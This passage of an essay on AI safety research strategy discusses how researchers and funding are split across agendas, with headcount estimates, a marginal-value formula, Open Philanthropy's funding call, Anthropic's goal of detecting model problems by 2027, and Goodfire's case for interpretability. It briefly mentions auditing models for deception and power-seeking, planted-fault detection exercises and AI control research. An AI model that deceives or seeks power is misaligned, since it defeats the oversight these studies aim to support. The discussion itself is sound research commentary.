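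*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts the reverse. The post rates five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research on seven factors, including the length of tasks, the need for insight and the quality of feedback. On a ten-point scale of how much automation would help, safety averages 5.21 and capabilities 6.45. The gap is much wider for feedback quality, where safety averages about 3.4 and capabilities about 7.5. The author spent about a week on the model, combined their own ratings with those of three chatbots, and asks readers to take the conclusions lightly.

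The difference in feedback quality is plausible even without the exact numbers, because capabilities researchers can usually measure what they want to improve. The post recommends turning more safety problems into ones with clear scores. It also suggests that a company could reserve each new model for safety research for the first month, before using it to improve capabilities.

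## How laboratories and funders divide their effort

A company that reserves a new model for safety research still has to decide which safety researchers get to use it. Hardly anyone in this debate, not even Segerie or Google DeepMind's interpretability team, wants all the resources to go to one approach. The disagreement is mostly about which approach should get the next researcher or dollar.

The answer depends on how good each approach is and on how many people already work on it. Early researchers usually take the most promising problems, so later ones tend to add less. A simple formula captures this:

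**Value produced = *a* × log(*n*)**

Here *n* is the number of researchers and *a* measures how good the approach is. Each doubling of *n* adds the same amount, so going from 10 researchers to 20 helps as much as going from 100 to 200. One more researcher adds about *a*/*n*. The numbers below are invented.

| | *a* | *n* | Value of one more researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach X | 2 | 300 | 0.0067 |
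| Approach Y | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |

The next person should join Y, even though X is twice as good. Two people could therefore agree that X is better and still disagree about where to send a newcomer.

Advice about where the next researcher should work also goes out of date as people follow it. Once 33 people have moved from X to Y, one more researcher would be equally useful in either. If 100 people read the same essay and all moved at once, the field would be worse off than before. The possible gain is also small, since moving exactly the right 33 people would help about as much as adding seven researchers to the 400.

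The formula overrates approaches with very few researchers. By this formula, an approach with one researcher and an *a* of 0.02, a hundredth of X's, should get the next person before either X or Y. But an approach may have few researchers because it is bad, and some research produces nothing until several people work on it together. Someone who argues that an approach is neglected still has to show that it is good.

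### How many people work on what

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022, counting part-time work as fractions of a full-time job. It estimates that another 500 did non-technical safety work in 2025, up from 100 in 2022.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives more detail by sorting about 800 links, mostly papers and posts from the year to November 2025, into research agendas. These are its figures for some approaches discussed in earlier sections.

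| Agenda | Full-time equivalents | Papers and posts listed |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering networks | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse autoencoders and similar methods | 50–100 | 44 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 | 3 |
| AI control | 5–50 | 22 |
| AI systems that explain other AI systems (Transluce) | 15–30 | 5 |
| Heuristic explanations (ARC) | 1–10 | 5 |
| Natural abstractions (Wentworth) | 1–10 | 10 |

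These are rough guesses. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and let the same people and papers appear under several agendas, so adding up the rows would double-count them. Arb estimates that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment", the routine training that makes companies' models behave better. That is nearly as many as the other estimate gives for the whole technical field, so the two estimates must use different definitions of safety research. A commenter from one of the listed organisations complained that the review listed three of the organisation's works under invented titles, probably written by a language model.

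The estimate for the pragmatic approach looks especially doubtful. The review's online entry, *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), names the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the people involved. The review's catch-all entry for other interpretability work has the same estimate and many of the same names, so somebody may have copied the details from one to the other.

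A 2026 count covers only papers at three large machine learning conferences. From their titles and abstracts, a language model classed 8.3% of the papers accepted in 2026 as AI safety, compared with 0.3% in 2019. Interpretability was the largest topic over the whole period, with 657 papers. AI control had only nine, although Arb Research lists 22 papers and posts on it from a single year. This suggests that conference papers are a poor guide to areas whose researchers publish elsewhere. The count also doesn't separate pragmatic interpretability from ambitious interpretability.

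DeepMind's team finds it "pretty hard to tell" whether too many people work on ambitious reverse-engineering. Reverse-engineering is a narrower category than curiosity-driven work, and the team is less sure how many of the people who discuss it actually do it. The team thinks sparse autoencoders have too much error to count as reverse-engineering, though others might include them.

Arb Research's figures imply that reverse-engineering has between 1.7 and 6.7 times as many researchers as the pragmatic approach, or between 2.5 and 10 times as many if work on sparse autoencoders is included. If the logarithmic formula is right, the next researcher should go to reverse-engineering only if its advantage in value is at least as large as this ratio. Someone who thinks full understanding would be three times as valuable therefore cannot tell from these counts where the next researcher should go.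 DeepMind's advice is plausible, but Leo Gao could accept every number and still reject it, because he may think reverse-engineering is ten times as good.

The value of *a* also varies from person to person, and DeepMind's team tells researchers to consider what they are unusually good at. A mathematician who is four times as productive on theory as on steering models should probably do theory, even if it is more crowded. Counts of whole approaches can also miss neglected topics within them. The team thinks it is much easier to make a large difference by studying reasoning models than sparse autoencoders, because fewer people have explored reasoning models.

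Companies could change their number of safety researchers more easily than they could divide those researchers perfectly. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five AI companies. If a company with 1,000 employees has 30 safety researchers, moving ten more people into safety increases its safety effort by a third. In the example with X and Y, dividing the existing researchers perfectly helped less than increasing their number by 2% would have.

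### What funders ask for

A funder can work out the theory of impact itself instead of asking every applicant for one. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical AI safety research. It planned to give roughly $40 million over five months, and more if it received enough good applications. Applicants had until 15 April to send a 300-word expression of interest, which left little room for a detailed theory of impact or early results.

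Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had already chosen 21 research areas and explained why each might make AI systems safer. An equal split of the money would have given each area a little under $2 million, but the funder's guide to the areas (Open Philanthropy, 2025) marked its favourite topics with a star and others with a dagger. The funder advised applicants with several ideas to avoid the dagger topics, for which it would set a high bar. It sends researchers who already know their interests straight to the relevant descriptions and tells newcomers to begin with the section that explains its choice of topics.

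An applicant who proposes work on a listed topic can therefore rely on the funder's theory of impact and concentrate on showing that the project is feasible. This keeps applicants from inventing the later steps. But if the funder has misjudged an area, the mistake affects every project in it, and a good idea that fits none of the 21 areas may have trouble getting money. Other funders also can't tell from a high bar whether a topic is unimportant or is important but already has enough researchers, and they should respond differently in each case.

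Open Philanthropy uses both kinds of reason in its separate call for work on AI governance. According to a summary of the call, it judges proposals on their theory of change and the applicant's track record, among other things. However, a track record is weaker evidence than traction, because it shows that the applicants have done good work before but not that their new method is making progress.

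Other funders support different kinds of research. Arb Research lists the UK AI Security Institute, which runs a grant programme called the Alignment Project, as the funder for work on *asymptotic guarantees*. Researchers in this area try to prove that a safety process would work if it had enough human data, training time and network capacity. Mathematicians can check such a proof, but developers would still have to find out whether it applies to a system with limited data. Arb Research also lists Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, as a funder of work on AI systems that explain other AI systems. Researchers can test those explanations on current models.

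Open Philanthropy's choices have had an outsized effect. In the 2026 count of conference papers, it appeared in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers, while no other philanthropic funder appeared in more than about ten. Project Hindsight's advice that every field should have several sources of money seems particularly relevant here, because researchers Open Philanthropy turns down may have few alternatives.

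### Anthropic's goal for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei set Anthropic the goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". His theory of impact is that developers could examine a finished model for deception, power-seeking and weaknesses to jailbreaks, train it further to address any problems they found, and then examine it again. He expected such checks to become an important part of how companies test their most capable models before release.

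Amodei recognised that researchers could identify every concept and circuit in a model without knowing how to use them to reduce risk. As evidence that they could close this gap, he cited an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one of its models. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, so 30 million would be at most 3% of the total.

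He would bet strongly on having a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose advanced models between 2030 and 2035, but he thought that AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive sooner, in 2026 or 2027. The goal for 2027 was therefore a less complete diagnostic method that might be ready in time. He also hoped that restrictions on selling chips to China would give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use to make interpretability more dependable.

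By October 2026, Anthropic had good examples of interpretability helping to find problems. Researchers had used it to find the training data that made Claude answer English messages in Russian, and to learn that a model had probably recognised that search results were fabricated. But these examples cannot show that the tools detect most problems, because nobody knows how many the tools have missed.

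A better test would be to give 100 models different faults, leave another 100 alone, and ask auditors who do not know which is which to examine them all. If they found 80 of the faults and wrongly flagged only five of the sound models, Anthropic could reasonably claim to have met the goal for faults of that kind. Natural faults might still be harder to find than planted ones. The Anthropic studies described in earlier sections show progress toward the goal, but they do not report a comparable detection rate, so they do not show that Anthropic has reached it.

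Amodei urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability. Eight months later, DeepMind's team announced its pragmatic approach. This may suit his goal of detecting most model problems by 2027 better than complete reverse-engineering, since a tool can detect them without explaining the whole model. Full understanding would matter more for the remaining problems.

### Goodfire's case for interpretability

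Goodfire, the interpretability company that worked with Rakuten, gets its funding from investors rather than grants. Its essay *On Optimism for Interpretability* describes a future in which engineers can trace a fault in a neural network to its cause and remove it, as they do with ordinary software. The essay's example is the sycophantic version of ChatGPT. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before its release that something was off. People noticed and fixed the problem without finding a circuit, as Potts had pointed out, but Goodfire thinks better tools might have helped the testers follow up on that feeling, so that the problem could be fixed before it affected the public. Nobody has shown that Goodfire's tools would have been good enough.

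Goodfire gives several reasons for expecting interpretability research to succeed. Models often represent what they learn in orderly ways. For example, its researchers could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Researchers can also measure every part of a neural network and repeat experiments as often as their computing budget allows, which biologists cannot do with an animal. Goodfire expects interpretability methods to improve with more compute, as other machine learning methods have. It also guesses that fewer than 150 people worldwide work on interpretability full-time, so many easy discoveries may remain.

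Goodfire is arguing for its own business, and it benefits if investors and potential employees believe that interpretability is promising and short of people. Its headcount for the field is a guess, and Arb Research's lowest estimates for just three kinds of interpretability already add up to 180, although some people may be counted more than once. Most of Goodfire's reasons concern technical success and do much less to show that success would reduce the risk of catastrophe. The company also describes many other uses for interpretability, such as designing proteins and new materials.

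Those other uses do give Goodfire useful feedback. With models of the physical world, researchers can check an interpretation against what scientists already know, and paying customers can show whether a tool works outside the laboratory. But customers pay for tools that solve their own problems, so revenue could grow without any progress on detecting a model that deceives its developers. Better debugging may also make models more capable as well as more reliable, as Segerie feared.

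Whether this is a good investment for AI safety depends partly on where the money would otherwise go. If investors would have put it into some other software company, safety research loses almost no funding. It may still lose researchers, because some of them might otherwise have worked directly on safety. Anthropic's spending on interpretability also has a commercial purpose. Amodei said the company would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage and was investing in interpretability startups, so its spending does not show how much it would pay for safety alone.

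### When a mixed portfolio makes sense

DeepMind's team describes ambitious reverse-engineering as "one bet among several", and many people would say the same of their own approach, often adding that nobody knows what will work. Such uncertainty is not always a reason to spread effort. If approach X has a 50% chance of an *a* of 4 and a 50% chance of an *a* of 0, its expected value is the same as if *a* were certainly 2, so it should get the same number of researchers. The reason to divide people between X and Y in the formula is that each additional researcher adds less. The best division is in proportion to *a*, or two to one.

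Uncertainty matters more when one success would be enough. For example, a funder might have to choose between giving its whole budget to one approach, which would then have a 30% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and splitting the budget equally between two similar approaches.

| Situation | Whole budget on one | Half on each |
|---|---|---|
| Each has a 20% chance with half the budget, and they fail independently | 30% | 36% |
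| Each has a 20% chance, but they succeed or fail together | 30% | 20% |
| Each has only a 10% chance with half the budget, and they fail independently | 30% | 19% |

Diversification helps only when projects are likely to fail for different reasons. Two interpretability projects may not meet that condition, since both could fail if nobody can reliably read the internals of a large model. A funder worried about that should combine interpretability with something that does not depend on it, such as AI control. Funders should also avoid spreading money across so many projects that each gets too little to succeed.

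Funding several approaches can also help people learn which one deserves more support. A small ambitious programme preserves skills that would take years to rebuild, and it can grow quickly if someone explains a much larger neural network than before. But this works only if funders adjust their spending in response to new results.

A funder may also divide its money to avoid disappointing anyone or having to defend a choice. Calling reverse-engineering "one bet among several" does not settle how much effort it should get, since the phrase is compatible with giving it 5% of the field's researchers or 40%.

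A single team does not need to decide how the whole field should divide its effort. OpenAI's researchers can pursue sparse networks while DeepMind's work on proxy tasks, and the field will be more diverse than either team. Splitting each team between every approach might leave each effort too small. But teams that read the same arguments may all move in the same direction. Funders are better placed to notice this because they see proposals from many teams.

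A funder that wants a portfolio could commit, for example, a quarter of its interpretability budget to ambitious work for two years. It would double that share if researchers could explain a network ten times as large as any they can explain today, and cut it to a tenth if they made no progress on outside tests. People could dispute these numbers, but applicants and critics would know what the funder believed and what would change its mind.
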